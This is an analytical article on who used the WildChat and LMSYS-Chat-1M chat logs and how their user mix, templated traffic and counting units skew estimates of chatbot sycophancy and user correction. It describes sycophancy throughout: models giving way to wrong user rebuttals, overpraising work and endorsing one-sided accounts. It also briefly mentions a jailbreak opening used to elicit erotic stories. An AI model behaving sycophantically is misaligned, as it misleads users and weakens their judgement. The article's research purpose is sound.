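# Who used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and how this skews estimates of sycophancy and user correction

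## What are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and what could make estimates from them wrong?

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections of conversations between people and AI chatbots. Each holds about a million conversations, which researchers recorded in 2023 and early 2024 on free websites that required no account. The companies behind the big chatbots have far larger records but rarely publish them, so these two collections have become a standard source for outsiders studying how people talk to chatbots. Researchers have also used them to train new models and write test questions.

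Researchers can also use these datasets to estimate how often a model is sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement, and how often users tell a model that it got something wrong. To do this, they label each conversation and calculate the share that shows the behaviour. That share describes the conversations in the dataset, but whether it applies more widely depends on who wrote the messages, which models replied, and exactly what the researchers counted.

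### Collection and consent

Wenting Zhao and colleagues made WildChat by giving away access to OpenAI's models. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the corpus, describes two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a service where developers host small web applications. One ran GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, both through OpenAI's API, the channel by which outside programs send text to a model. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree on two separate screens that the team could collect and publish what they wrote. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the team gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. (The paper elsewhere gives 1,009,245 conversations.)

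Because WildChat used the API, its visitors did not get quite the same product as on OpenAI's own site. The Allen Institute for AI notes on its WildChat page that GPT-4 sometimes gave its version as GPT-3 in WildChat but answered correctly on ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT included hidden instructions.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,000,000 conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected from April to August 2023 on a free website that offered 25 models. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. They did not have to register, and they consented by accepting the terms of use. The team tried to remove personal information but deliberately kept unsafe conversations, duplicates and low-quality material.

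A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) dates its start to April 2023, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found conversations from 9 March. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the public file has only 3.20 million conversations, because the publishers removed 1.54 million that they classed as toxic. About 331,000 of the remaining entries are duplicates, and another 759,000 also appear in the first release. The file also contains templated prompts, near-identical messages that look machine-submitted. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations opened with the same 500 characters, and 39% of the public file met that test. A study that says only that it used "WildChat" omits important details, such as which release it used and whether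 it removed duplicates or templated prompts.

| | WildChat (first release) | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| IP addresses counted by the team | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Consent | Two consent screens | Terms of use |
| Time of each conversation | Yes | No |
| User identifier in the release | Hashed IP address | None |
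| Location | Country and state or region, estimated from the address | None |
| Language and model name | Yes | Yes |
| Age, occupation, purpose | No | No |

Both datasets lack information about their users. The LMSYS team knew how many IP addresses its visitors came from but released no user identifiers, so outside researchers cannot group that dataset's conversations by user, as Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW*. They can try to do so in WildChat. Neither dataset shows whether a message came from a student, a novelist or an engineer testing a product. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of storytelling in WildChat, treats the users' demographics as unknown and guesses that they may include people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people keen to push the model towards prohibited content. Some users mention their job or age in passing, but there is no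 reason to think that they resemble the users who don't.

### The hashed IP address as a stand-in for a user

A hash function turns an IP address into a string of characters that is hard to convert back. The same address always produces the same string, so researchers can tell that two conversations came from one connection without knowing which connection it was. Most user-level studies of WildChat treat each string as one person.

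This counts one person as several when they move from home to office, switch from laptop to phone, or get a new address from their internet provider. In WildChat, an address sometimes changes in the middle of a conversation. The same method also counts several people as one when they share a connection, as students on a campus network may do. Splitting a heavy user into several light ones makes the log look less concentrated among a few users than it is, and merging users makes it look more concentrated.

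To limit merging in WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every hashed address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 of some 1.8 million addresses, but those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public file. Some presumably belonged to campuses or automated services and others may have belonged to very busy individuals, but nothing in the data distinguishes them. No comparable filter exists for splitting. *PromptPrint* (2026), which tried to recognise WildChat users by their writing, treats both errors as noise inherent in the dataset.

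### Three forms of sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for behaviours that have little in common on the surface. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Almost all the experts thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. This matters in practice because a model's ranking can depend on which behaviour a benchmark tests. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of the models tested on SycEval, which uses factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses requests for advice.

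Giving way under pushback is the form that researchers have studied most. A user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, the user writes "I think it's Sydney", and the model apologises and agrees. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this move from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy. It uses "progressive" for a move from wrong to right, which is simply what a model ought to do when a user catches a mistake. (Ye and colleagues gloss "progressive" differently, as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal, so the labels need checking in every study.)

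A model can give undue praise even when there is no dispute, such as when a user pastes in a clumsy poem and the model calls it brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement as adopting the user's position, and praise as rating the position, the work or the person highly. Most of the excessive praise in that study was for what users had produced rather than for the users themselves.

The third form is endorsing the user's account. A user describes a quarrel, and the model blames the other person based only on the user's side. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's own chatbot, gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have measured sycophancy by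 whether a model endorses users' actions in personal conflicts and whether it fails to question their framing, among other ways. There is usually no correct answer to check against in these cases, so deciding whether a reply is sycophantic depends on someone's judgement of what a fair reply would have been.

Each form of sycophancy requires a particular kind of user message. A model can cave in only if a user disputes its answer, and it can overpraise a poem only if a user shares one. In a log made up mostly of requests for Python scripts, undue praise of poetry and one-sided verdicts on marriages will be rare, however prone the model is to both.

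### Correction, negative feedback and pushback

A user correction is a user turn saying that the model's previous answer was wrong, with or without giving the right answer ("That's wrong, the function returns a list" or just "That's wrong"). Negative feedback is a broader category that includes any user turn showing dissatisfaction with the previous reply, such as a rephrased request ("No, I meant a summary for children") or a request for missing detail ("You left out the dates"). Pushback means disputing or rejecting what the model said, whether or not the model was right. It can concern a fact, a judgement ("No, she was obviously flirting with me") or a refusal.

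The categories overlap, and users' corrections can be wrong. The user who insists on Sydney is correcting the model, pushing back and mistaken in one message. Counting corrections is therefore an unreliable way to count model errors, because it includes users' mistakes and misses any errors that users didn't notice or mention.

The measured rate of user correction depends heavily on what the researcher counts as correction. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) distinguishes telling the model it was wrong from rephrasing a request and from asking for clarification. In 300 conversations annotated by hand, rephrasing and clarification were the most frequent. Treating all negative feedback as correction will therefore overstate how often users catch mistakes.

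Most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that reads and labels each conversation, because a million conversations are too many to label by hand. *WildReward* (2026) used one to sort 10,000 follow-up turns from WildChat and found about 17% negative and 82% neutral. The judge was usually accurate on the negative turns, but some of them were complaints about justified refusals. Other labels are less reliable. When Hicke and Tomlinson marked by hand whether users had completed their tasks in 300 WildChat conversations, they agreed on only 62%. Much of the disagreement came from conversations with no real task, such as a bare "Hi".

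### The target population and the overall rate

The target population is the users and conversations a study is meant to draw conclusions about, such as everyone who uses a mainstream chatbot this year. The people in both logs selected themselves by finding the site, wanting what it offered and accepting that strangers might read their messages, so neither log is a random sample of any such population. The Allen Institute for AI warns that a chatbot on Hugging Face mainly attracts developers and others in IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid if they had to register. Zheng and colleagues describe most visitors to their own site as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models.

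A large sample doesn't correct for differences between the people in the log and the people outside it. If a million independent conversations show a rate of 10%, the standard error from random sampling is about 0.03 percentage points. That figure doesn't include the error from those differences, which could be a hundred times larger.

The effect of the mix follows from a simple identity. Divide the conversations into groups that do not overlap. Then

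**overall rate = sum over groups of (share of the group × rate in the group)**

or, in symbols, R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of group i and rᵢ the rate within it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is sycophantic in 2% of conversations about code and 20% of conversations about relationships.

| | Rate in the group | Share in the log | Share in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
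| Code | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| Relationships | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall rate** | | **3.8%** | **11%** |

The model is the same in both columns, and so is its rate for each kind of user. The overall rate nearly triples because more people ask about relationships.

Old models add a separate error, because the rates within groups change as well. Writing w* and r* for the shares and rates in the target population, the gap between the true rate and the log's rate is

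R* − R = Σ (wᵢ* − wᵢ)rᵢ + Σ wᵢ*(rᵢ* − rᵢ)

The first sum is the error from the mix of users, and the second is the error from outdated rates. Suppose newer models are half as sycophantic as those in the log, at 1% in one group and 10% in the other. The true overall rate is then 5.5%. The log's mix of users lowers its estimate by 7.2 points and its older models raise it by 5.5, so the errors partly cancel and the estimate of 3.8% is only 1.7 points too low. Correcting only the mix would give 11%, which is 5.5 points too high.

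Real rates vary between topics about as much as the invented ones. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of these conversations, so they contributed about 3 of the 9 percentage points. If their share doubled and the other topics shrank in proportion, the overall rate would rise to roughly 11%, even if Claude behaved the same way within each topic.

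The identity also lets us check published figures. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and about 15% of the rest, which implies an overall sycophancy rate of about 10.4%, not the published 9%. Rounding alone does not explain the difference, so the figures probably describe slightly different sets of conversations.

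The rate in a group also depends on more than the model. Kireyev measured how much a refusal lowers the chance that the user sends another message. For one fixed version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 percentage points in WildChat's general traffic and 2.9 points in a pool limited to prompts that a moderation tool had scored as risky. Users who react so differently to a refusal may well also differ in how readily they correct a mistake.

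### Rates per turn, per conversation and per user

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 conversations from ten users, one user has 91 of the conversations and never corrects the model. The other nine have one conversation each, and three of them correct the model once. Every conversation has four follow-up turns, meaning user messages after the first. Corrections then occur in 0.75% of follow-up turns (3 of 400) and 3% of conversations, and 30% of users have made one. All three figures are correct, but someone who reads only that "users correct the model 3% of the time" can't tell which kind of rate it is.

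The unit of counting determines which users most affect an estimate. Counting turns gives most weight to people who hold long conversations, and counting conversations gives most weight to people who come back often. Counting users weighs everyone equally, provided the researcher can tell users apart. Anthropic could, and filtering for unique users reduced its sample from a million conversations to roughly 639,000. WildReward's 17% is a share of follow-up turns, and converting it into a share of conversations or users requires knowing how the negative turns are spread across them. In WildChat, splitting one person's conversations across several addresses directly changes the per-user figure. If each of the three correcting users above stayed whole while the power user's conversations came from 21 addresses, the log would show 30 "users", of whom 10% had made a correction.

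Estimates are also less certain than they appear when the same users contribute multiple conversations. In 29,936 WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5, Kireyev found that refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, and the effect was statistically significant when each conversation was treated as independent. Grouping the conversations by their 10,130 hashed addresses made the standard error 6.55 times larger, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. For that estimate, the conversations provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. The same calculation isn't possible for LMSYS-Chat-1M because its release doesn't include addresses.

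## How do WildChat's users differ from those of mainstream chatbots?

Nobody surveyed WildChat's users, so even its creators can only infer who they were. The Allen Institute for AI points to the users' anonymity and to the chatbots being hosted on Hugging Face, which attracts developers. The chatbots were also free and, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes, lacked the rate limits of a regular account, which may have appealed most to people who wanted to send a lot of messages.

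These explanations are plausible, but estimating proportions requires comparing WildChat with the records of an ordinary commercial chatbot, which outsiders can rarely get. Hicke and Tomlinson could get them because Tomlinson works at Microsoft and Hicke was an intern there.

### The comparison with Bing Copilot

Bing Copilot was the chatbot Microsoft tied to its search engine. Hicke and Tomlinson started with all conversations in its English-language interface from January to September 2024. They wanted to follow people from their first conversation, but the logs don't mark it, so they dropped everyone who had used Copilot before April and assumed that most of the rest were new. They drew two samples from what remained. One has about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in all, and represents Copilot's traffic as a whole. The other has all 812,650 conversations that 11,905 users had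 from April to September.

Hicke and Tomlinson deliberately sampled far more heavy Copilot users than a random draw would include. They picked about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, another 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more. They classed users with 1 to 10 active days as low-activity, 11 to 25 as middle-activity, and 26 or more as high-activity. Most Copilot users are low-activity, but about half of the sample is high-activity, so the results only make sense group by group.

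They split WildChat-4.8M the same way, treating each hashed IP address as a user. After dropping addresses that looked shared, they had 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million addresses. For the main analysis, they kept only conversations from before September 2024. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each conversation from both products with one of nine intents (what the user wanted done, such as summarising a text) and one of thirty domains (the subject, such as travel), and judged whether the chatbot had completed the task.

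| Share of conversations | Copilot, low-activity users | Copilot, high-activity users | WildChat, low-activity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Machine learning and AI | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
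| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Among people who used each service on only a few days, creative writing was six times as common in WildChat as in Copilot, programming was nearly three times as common, and travel was about a fifth as common.

This only partly supports the creators' guess about developers. Creative writing was a larger subject in WildChat than programming. WildChat's visitors were more likely than Copilot's to want code written, but much less likely to ask general questions about computers and electronics. Programming, machine learning, data analysis and computers together made up about 23% of low-activity conversations in WildChat and 18% in Copilot. Students and hobbyists also write code, so a conversation about code doesn't prove that its author was a developer.

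To compare all the subjects at once, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of shares lie from their average and is zero when the sets are identical. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of subject i in the two logs and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

**JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)**

WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, according to a study comparing the two. The difference between WildChat's users and Copilot's low-activity users was 0.34 for intents and 0.28 for domains, compared with 0.26 and 0.19 for high-activity users.

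The reported 0.28 is probably the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and can't exceed 0.83 when computed with natural logarithms. The published domain shares of the two low-activity groups give a divergence of about 0.085, and its square root is 0.29. Creative writing accounts for more than 40% of the 0.085, and programming for about another 14%.

What users want from the chatbot differs even more than the subjects they discuss. In the first ten days of the Copilot sample, 62% of conversations were simple factual lookups and 6% were requests to generate text. By the last ten days, in September 2024, lookups had fallen to 49% and text generation had risen to 12%. In WildChat, text generation rose from 23% to 55% over the period that Hicke and Tomlinson analysed. So by the summer of 2024, users asked the model to write or rewrite something in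 more than half of WildChat's conversations, compared with roughly one in nine on Copilot.

### Templated prompts and API-like traffic

Some of WildChat's users were computer programs. The chatbots were free, so anyone who could automate the web page could use them instead of OpenAI's paid API. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates in WildChat-4.8M, and the ten most common account for over 15% of the public file.

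The largest template, with 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play an AI called Zexy in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. Somebody had apparently connected the free model to the game's chat. Other templates were used thousands of times to decide whether a text is a job advertisement, put recipe ingredients into a standard format, or pick out named entities in financial text.

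This traffic arrived in bursts after September 2024, when the daily numbers of conversations and addresses rose sharply and the share of conversations from addresses seen before dropped. Removing the templated conversations shrank the spikes by more than half, but the counts stayed abnormally high, presumably because the filter looks for identical opening words and misses scripts that vary them. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore discarded everything from September 2024 onwards. The first WildChat release ends several months earlier, so it doesn't include these spikes.

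Two other figures fit this account. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average user message is 1,993 tokens, or word pieces, in the public WildChat-4.8M file, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A few very long messages can raise an average a lot, but people rarely type anything that long into a chat box. The paper also counts 1.83 million addresses for 3.2 million conversations, or about 1.7 conversations per address. The first release had about five. Scripts that spread their requests over many addresses would cause such a drop, but so would many one-time visitors.

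The second most common template, with 145,547 conversations, asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It is the only one of the top ten that isn't concentrated in the late spikes, and people may well have copied it from a website and pasted it in by hand rather than sent it with a script. A filter that removes all templated conversations would also remove these people's conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson kept templated conversations from before the cut in their main analysis. They report that removing them makes no significant difference to WildChat's trends, but they don't give domain shares without them. GPT-4o-mini may have classified some Midjourney requests as creative writing, in which case part of the 21.6% is image prompts rather than stories.

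Scripts lower the estimated rate of user correction because their conversations count toward the total but almost never contain a correction. A program that sends a recipe and collects the reply won't send a follow-up message if the model gets the quantity of flour wrong.

### Were they power users?

Hicke and Tomlinson describe WildChat as heavily skewed towards "highly proficient" power users. They have good evidence that WildChat's users are unusual, but it is less clear that heavy use or proficiency is what makes them unusual.

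WildChat's data identifies people by IP address, which makes differences between its users hard to interpret. On Copilot, more active users held longer conversations, wrote more complex sentences and chose different tasks from their earliest days on the service. In WildChat these differences nearly vanish, except between people who came once and those who visited on two or more days. This could mean that even WildChat's occasional visitors were the kind of people who use chatbots heavily, or that one heavy user appears as several light ones because their address kept changing. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat their user-level results for WildChat with caution. Changing addresses can't explain the difference in the overall mix of conversations, though, because the share about fiction doesn't depend on which user each conversation is assigned to.

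The sampling probably understates the difference between Copilot's and WildChat's low-activity users. Copilot's low-activity group has as many people with ten active days as with one, whereas WildChat's includes everyone active on ten days or fewer, most of whom used it on only one day. Copilot users look more like WildChat's as they become more active, so a low-activity Copilot group with the natural proportion of one-day users would probably differ even more from WildChat.

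Bing Copilot is also an unusual baseline because it is built around search. Early in the sample, 5% of its conversations were attempts to reach a website, such as typing "facebook". Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared by public link from five products and used a single classifier to sort the messages by topic. On Perplexity, an AI search service, 63.3% of messages sought information, compared with 34.2% on ChatGPT. People who share conversations aren't typical users either, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that WildChat and Copilot differ partly because people use chatbots and search tools for different things. Language may also contribute, because the Copilot sample covers only the English interface, whereas WildChat includes large numbers of Russian and Chinese speakers.

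The evidence that WildChat's users were proficient is weak. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, marked at least 70% of low-activity users' tasks as completed for every intent except reaching a website. But Hicke and Tomlinson's own hand labels agreed poorly with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the judge matched one of them on 52% of conversations and the other on 39%. They had deliberately included equal numbers of each label, and after adjusting for how common the labels really are, they estimate agreement of 72% and 81%. They still concluded that the judge mostly detected whether the user had a concrete task at all. A high completion rate in WildChat therefore suggests that its users gave definite instructions, which takes no special skill.

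The labels behind the divergence figures are more reliable. Mengting Wan and colleagues (2024), who designed the original prompts for intent and domain, measured agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators and found kappas of 0.57 and 0.70. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini with slightly altered prompts and didn't repeat that check.

Creative writing is the biggest problem with describing WildChat's users as "power users". High-activity Copilot users devoted 6.4% of their conversations to it, less than a third of the share among WildChat's low-activity users, and this gap accounts for about half of the remaining divergence between the two groups. Heavy use can explain some of WildChat's extra programming, but most of the creative writing must have another cause, such as anonymity, free access or word of mouth among writers. The true difference is probably larger, because the public file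 leaves out conversations classed as toxic. The judge labelled only 0.4% of low-activity users' remaining conversations as adult content.

### ChatGPT as a second yardstick

ChatGPT is in some ways a fairer comparison, since WildChat offered models from the same company without a search engine attached. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from OpenAI's records, 1.5 million of them according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. Computer programming was 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, according to a post on the blog forklightning by David Deming, who co-wrote the study.

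Few of OpenAI's categories match Hicke and Tomlinson's. Programming is the closest match, and WildChat's low-activity users, at 14.5%, were more than three times as likely as ChatGPT's users to be asking about code. OpenAI's scheme has a category for writing fiction, but Hicke and Tomlinson's "creative writing" also includes poems, songs and the editing of other people's drafts.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) provides a better match. It applied OpenAI's published classification prompts to the 37,845 WildChat-4.8M conversations from Australian addresses, then compared the broad categories with OpenAI Signals, the company's continuing update of the ChatGPT study. The figures for individual topics in the last four rows below come from forklightning.

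| | WildChat, Australia (share of conversations) | ChatGPT, worldwide (share of messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking for information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Writing, all kinds | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Editing or criticising the user's text | 8.1% | 10.6% |
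| Translation | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Computer programming | 6.1% | 4.2% |

The clearest difference from ChatGPT, as from Copilot, is that WildChat's users more often wanted the model to make things. ChatGPT users asked for information or advice about as often as they asked the model to produce something, while users in WildChat's Australian conversations asked it to produce something five times as often. This gives the model fewer chances to be sycophantic by siding with the user in a quarrel or endorsing a doubtful plan. Programming is only slightly more common than on ChatGPT, and Ma and colleagues also found that it was less common than fiction (8.5%), so the Australian data give little support to the idea that WildChat mostly records developers at work.

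Ma and colleagues suggest that the figures may reflect a local way of using ChatGPT, but warn that neither sample was designed for such a comparison. Their other results suggest that WildChat itself is part of the explanation. They labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and the work-related share was 40.9% in the United Kingdom, 51.0% in the United States, 53.0% in Canada and 83.8% in China. All four shares exceed the worldwide ChatGPT figure, although the United Kingdom's is only slightly higher.

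The two columns also count different things, which matters a great deal for some topics. In the Australian data, conversations about tutoring averaged 3.13 turns and those about translation 1.35. Translation is about one and a half times as common as tutoring when counted by conversation, but tutoring is one and a half times as common as translation when counted by turn. If Australian conversations averaged 1.61 turns, as Yan and colleagues found for the public file as a whole, tutoring would make up about 11% of turns, and the apparent shortfall against ChatGPT would disappear. Counting by turn could close the gap in requests to produce something only if those conversations were far shorter than the rest.

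ChatGPT's users have changed as well. The forklightning post reports that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in the year to July 2025, while messages unrelated to work grew from about half of the total to 73%. The Signals figures that Ma and colleagues used put the non-work share at 62.7%, so the baseline differs by about ten points between editions. WildChat's first release dates from 2023 and early 2024, when ChatGPT's users were probably more technical than they are now, so the sample was closer to ChatGPT's users then than it is to today's.

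OpenAI's more recent figures confirm the general pattern. In *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses, and images and other media have risen to 7.8% of messages. *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. WildChat's surplus of programming would therefore look smaller if compared with everything people now do with AI.

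WildChat seems to have moved towards personal conversation in only one category, self-expression, and that change may not be real. In the Australian data, the category's share stayed below 10% for most of 2023 and 2024, then climbed to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were growing more comfortable using the chatbot for reflection and personal matters. But they didn't remove templated prompts, and the rise falls within the period that Hicke and Tomlinson discarded because of API-like traffic. OpenAI's scheme counts greetings, chitchat, games and role play as self-expression, so a classifier would probably also put messages to a game's chat persona, such as Zexy, in that category. The Australian conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, so hardly anyone replied to the model's answer. Researchers studying how chatbots treat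 people who confide in them could easily mistake this traffic for a rise in confiding. To check, they would need to search the Australian conversations for the known templates and recalculate the monthly shares without them.

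## Who chatted on the LMSYS site, and how many came to evaluate models?

Probably only about 15% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and at most about a quarter, came from completed comparisons in Chatbot Arena, the part of the LMSYS site where visitors compared the answers of anonymous models. Most of the rest seem to have come from visitors who knew which model they were talking to, and nobody recorded why they came. Researchers often describe the whole dataset as Chatbot Arena data. If it were, most of its users would have been testing models, and their riddles and trick questions would reveal little about how people treat a chatbot they rely on.

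### Three ways to chat

Visitors to the site could chat with a single model, pick two models and read their replies side by side, or enter battle mode, in which the site chose two models and hid their names until the visitor voted. In a battle, the visitor could keep chatting or vote for one of the replies, a tie, or "both are bad".

Zheng and colleagues call the Arena a gamified platform and say they regularly published leaderboards to keep attracting visitors. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first in *Chatbot Arena*, about a week after the launch. They ranked nine models using 4,700 votes and invited readers to cast more. The leaderboards evidently worked, since voting spiked whenever the team added models or updated the rankings, according to its later paper, also called *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

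Visitors who didn't choose a model got Vicuna-13B, the site's default. LMSYS built it by further training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that users of ChatGPT-style chatbots had shared.

### How much of the data came from battles?

Zheng and colleagues took the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations from all three of the site's interfaces, and their dataset card lists both the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena as sources. Two later papers describe the dataset in ways that fit only part of it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) says it comes from Chatbot Arena, where users rank answers from two anonymous models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) calls the conversations "evaluation sessions".

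The released records don't show which interface a visitor used, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The LMSYS team could evidently tell, because it drew benchmark questions from a subset it identified as coming from the Arena, but its paper gives no breakdown by interface. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the split indirectly.

Vicuna-13B has 490,712 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 67 times as many as GPT-4. Battle mode picked models more or less at random, so it can't have produced a gap that large. Nearly all of Vicuna's conversations must have come from people who chose it or accepted the default.

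The number of votes gives a rough count of completed battles. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reports about 53,000 votes by 20 July 2023, and the *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) reports just over 130,000 by 7 December. If votes arrived at a steady pace between those dates, there were about 76,000 by the end of August, when data collection ended. Each battle could add at most two conversations to the dataset, one per model, so completed battles would account for up to 152,000 conversations, or 15% of the dataset. Even if all 130,000 votes had come in by August, the share would be at most 26%.

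This calculation leaves out battles that visitors abandoned without voting, so a second estimate includes them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each have about 7,400 conversations. Many of these probably came from battles, because *Chatbot Arena Compares Chatbots Side by Side*, a DeepLearning.AI article from the summer of 2023, reports that battle mode included proprietary models while the side-by-side menu offered only 16 open ones. If battles supplied 7,400 conversations for each of the 25 models, they would make up about 19% of the dataset. The true share could be well above or below that, because models joined at different times and the site picked some more often than others.

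Most visitors probably never voted. By 20 July, votes had come from 19,000 IP addresses. If the average number of votes per address stayed the same, about 27,000 addresses had voted by the end of August, equal to 13% of the number that the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations came from.

The site's traffic also suggests that voting was a minor activity. The developers of vLLM, software the site used to run some of its models, reported that it handled an average of 30,000 requests a day in spring 2023. The total in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) works out to about 740 anonymous votes a day between 24 April and 19 June. A typical completed battle needed two or three replies, so completed battles would have used about 6% as many requests as vLLM handled.

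People's first messages differed between models, which is also evidence against the data coming mainly from battles. In battle mode, visitors write their first message without knowing which models will answer, so first messages should be much the same for every model. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of English first messages that a moderation tool flagged as harassment or hate varied about fifteenfold between models, even with duplicate messages removed. Some of that variation could be due to when each model was online, but a gap that wide suggests that many visitors chose a model for what they wanted to do with it.

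Researchers might be able to identify some battles in the released data. Both models in a battle receive the same first message, so two records with identical openings and different models could come from one battle. Researchers could also search the data for conversations that appear in a separate Arena release, which contains the text and votes of 33,000 battles from April to June 2023. But popular test questions also recur across models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps to separate these coincidences from real pairs.

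Even a perfect split by interface wouldn't show how many people came to evaluate models, because someone who opened the Vicuna demo to see whether an open model could match ChatGPT was evaluating it without entering a battle. Chiang and colleagues expected the Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, as Zheng and colleagues had said of the whole site, but neither team reports a survey. Both teams knew the site well, so their impression deserves some weight, but it can't be turned into a percentage.

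### What visitors asked about

Zheng and colleagues sorted messages from 100,000 randomly chosen English conversations by topic. They dropped messages shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, converted the rest into numerical representations of their meaning, and used an algorithm to cluster them into 20 groups. GPT-4 then summarised the 100 messages closest to the centre of each group.

Five of the groups concerned coding and software, and Zheng and colleagues write that most questions were about these subjects. Three groups contained unsafe material, and most of the others covered ordinary uses such as general knowledge, business questions and help with writing. Two groups consisted largely of messages built from the same template, and the researchers suspect that scripts submitted these in batches. They warn that the topics might not reflect real-world use, and they left removing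 duplicates to later work.

Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, did remove them. They started with the 777,000 English conversations and discarded any whose first message appeared more than three times. They also discarded conversations whose first message shared its first or last 25 characters with another. That left 295,000, which they sorted into 150 topics and then into broader categories:

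| Category | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 132,000 | 45% |
| Coding | 53,000 | 18% |
| Content creation | 39,000 | 13% |
| Role play | 9,000 | 3% |
| Various | 61,000 | 21% |

Coding is much less dominant here than in Zheng and colleagues' account, perhaps partly because Schneider and colleagues counted machine learning and maths problems as knowledge questions. Their filter may also have removed many genuine coding requests, because unrelated users who begin with "Write a Python function to" share the same first 25 characters. The filter would also catch battles wherever the dataset contains both models' conversations, so the cleaned data may include fewer evaluators than the original.

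As with WildChat's Midjourney template, a prompt that appears many times wasn't necessarily automated. Schneider and colleagues' main example is "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", which appears almost 1,000 times. Zheng and colleagues reproduce a jailbreak conversation that opens with "Write a single dot." and continues with a series of instructions for an erotic story. Some of the copies may therefore come from people who pasted the same opening into every new chat.

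*FactBench* (2024), which turned LMSYS prompts into a test of factual accuracy, started with 516,771 English prompts. It discarded 31% because they contained anonymised text and 12% because they were duplicates, which left 294,333. Schneider and colleagues ended up with almost the same number, but they mostly removed different things. *FactBench* attributes thousands of identical prompts to "some users", although no one can tell from the public release how many people sent them.

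### Testing a model and needing an answer

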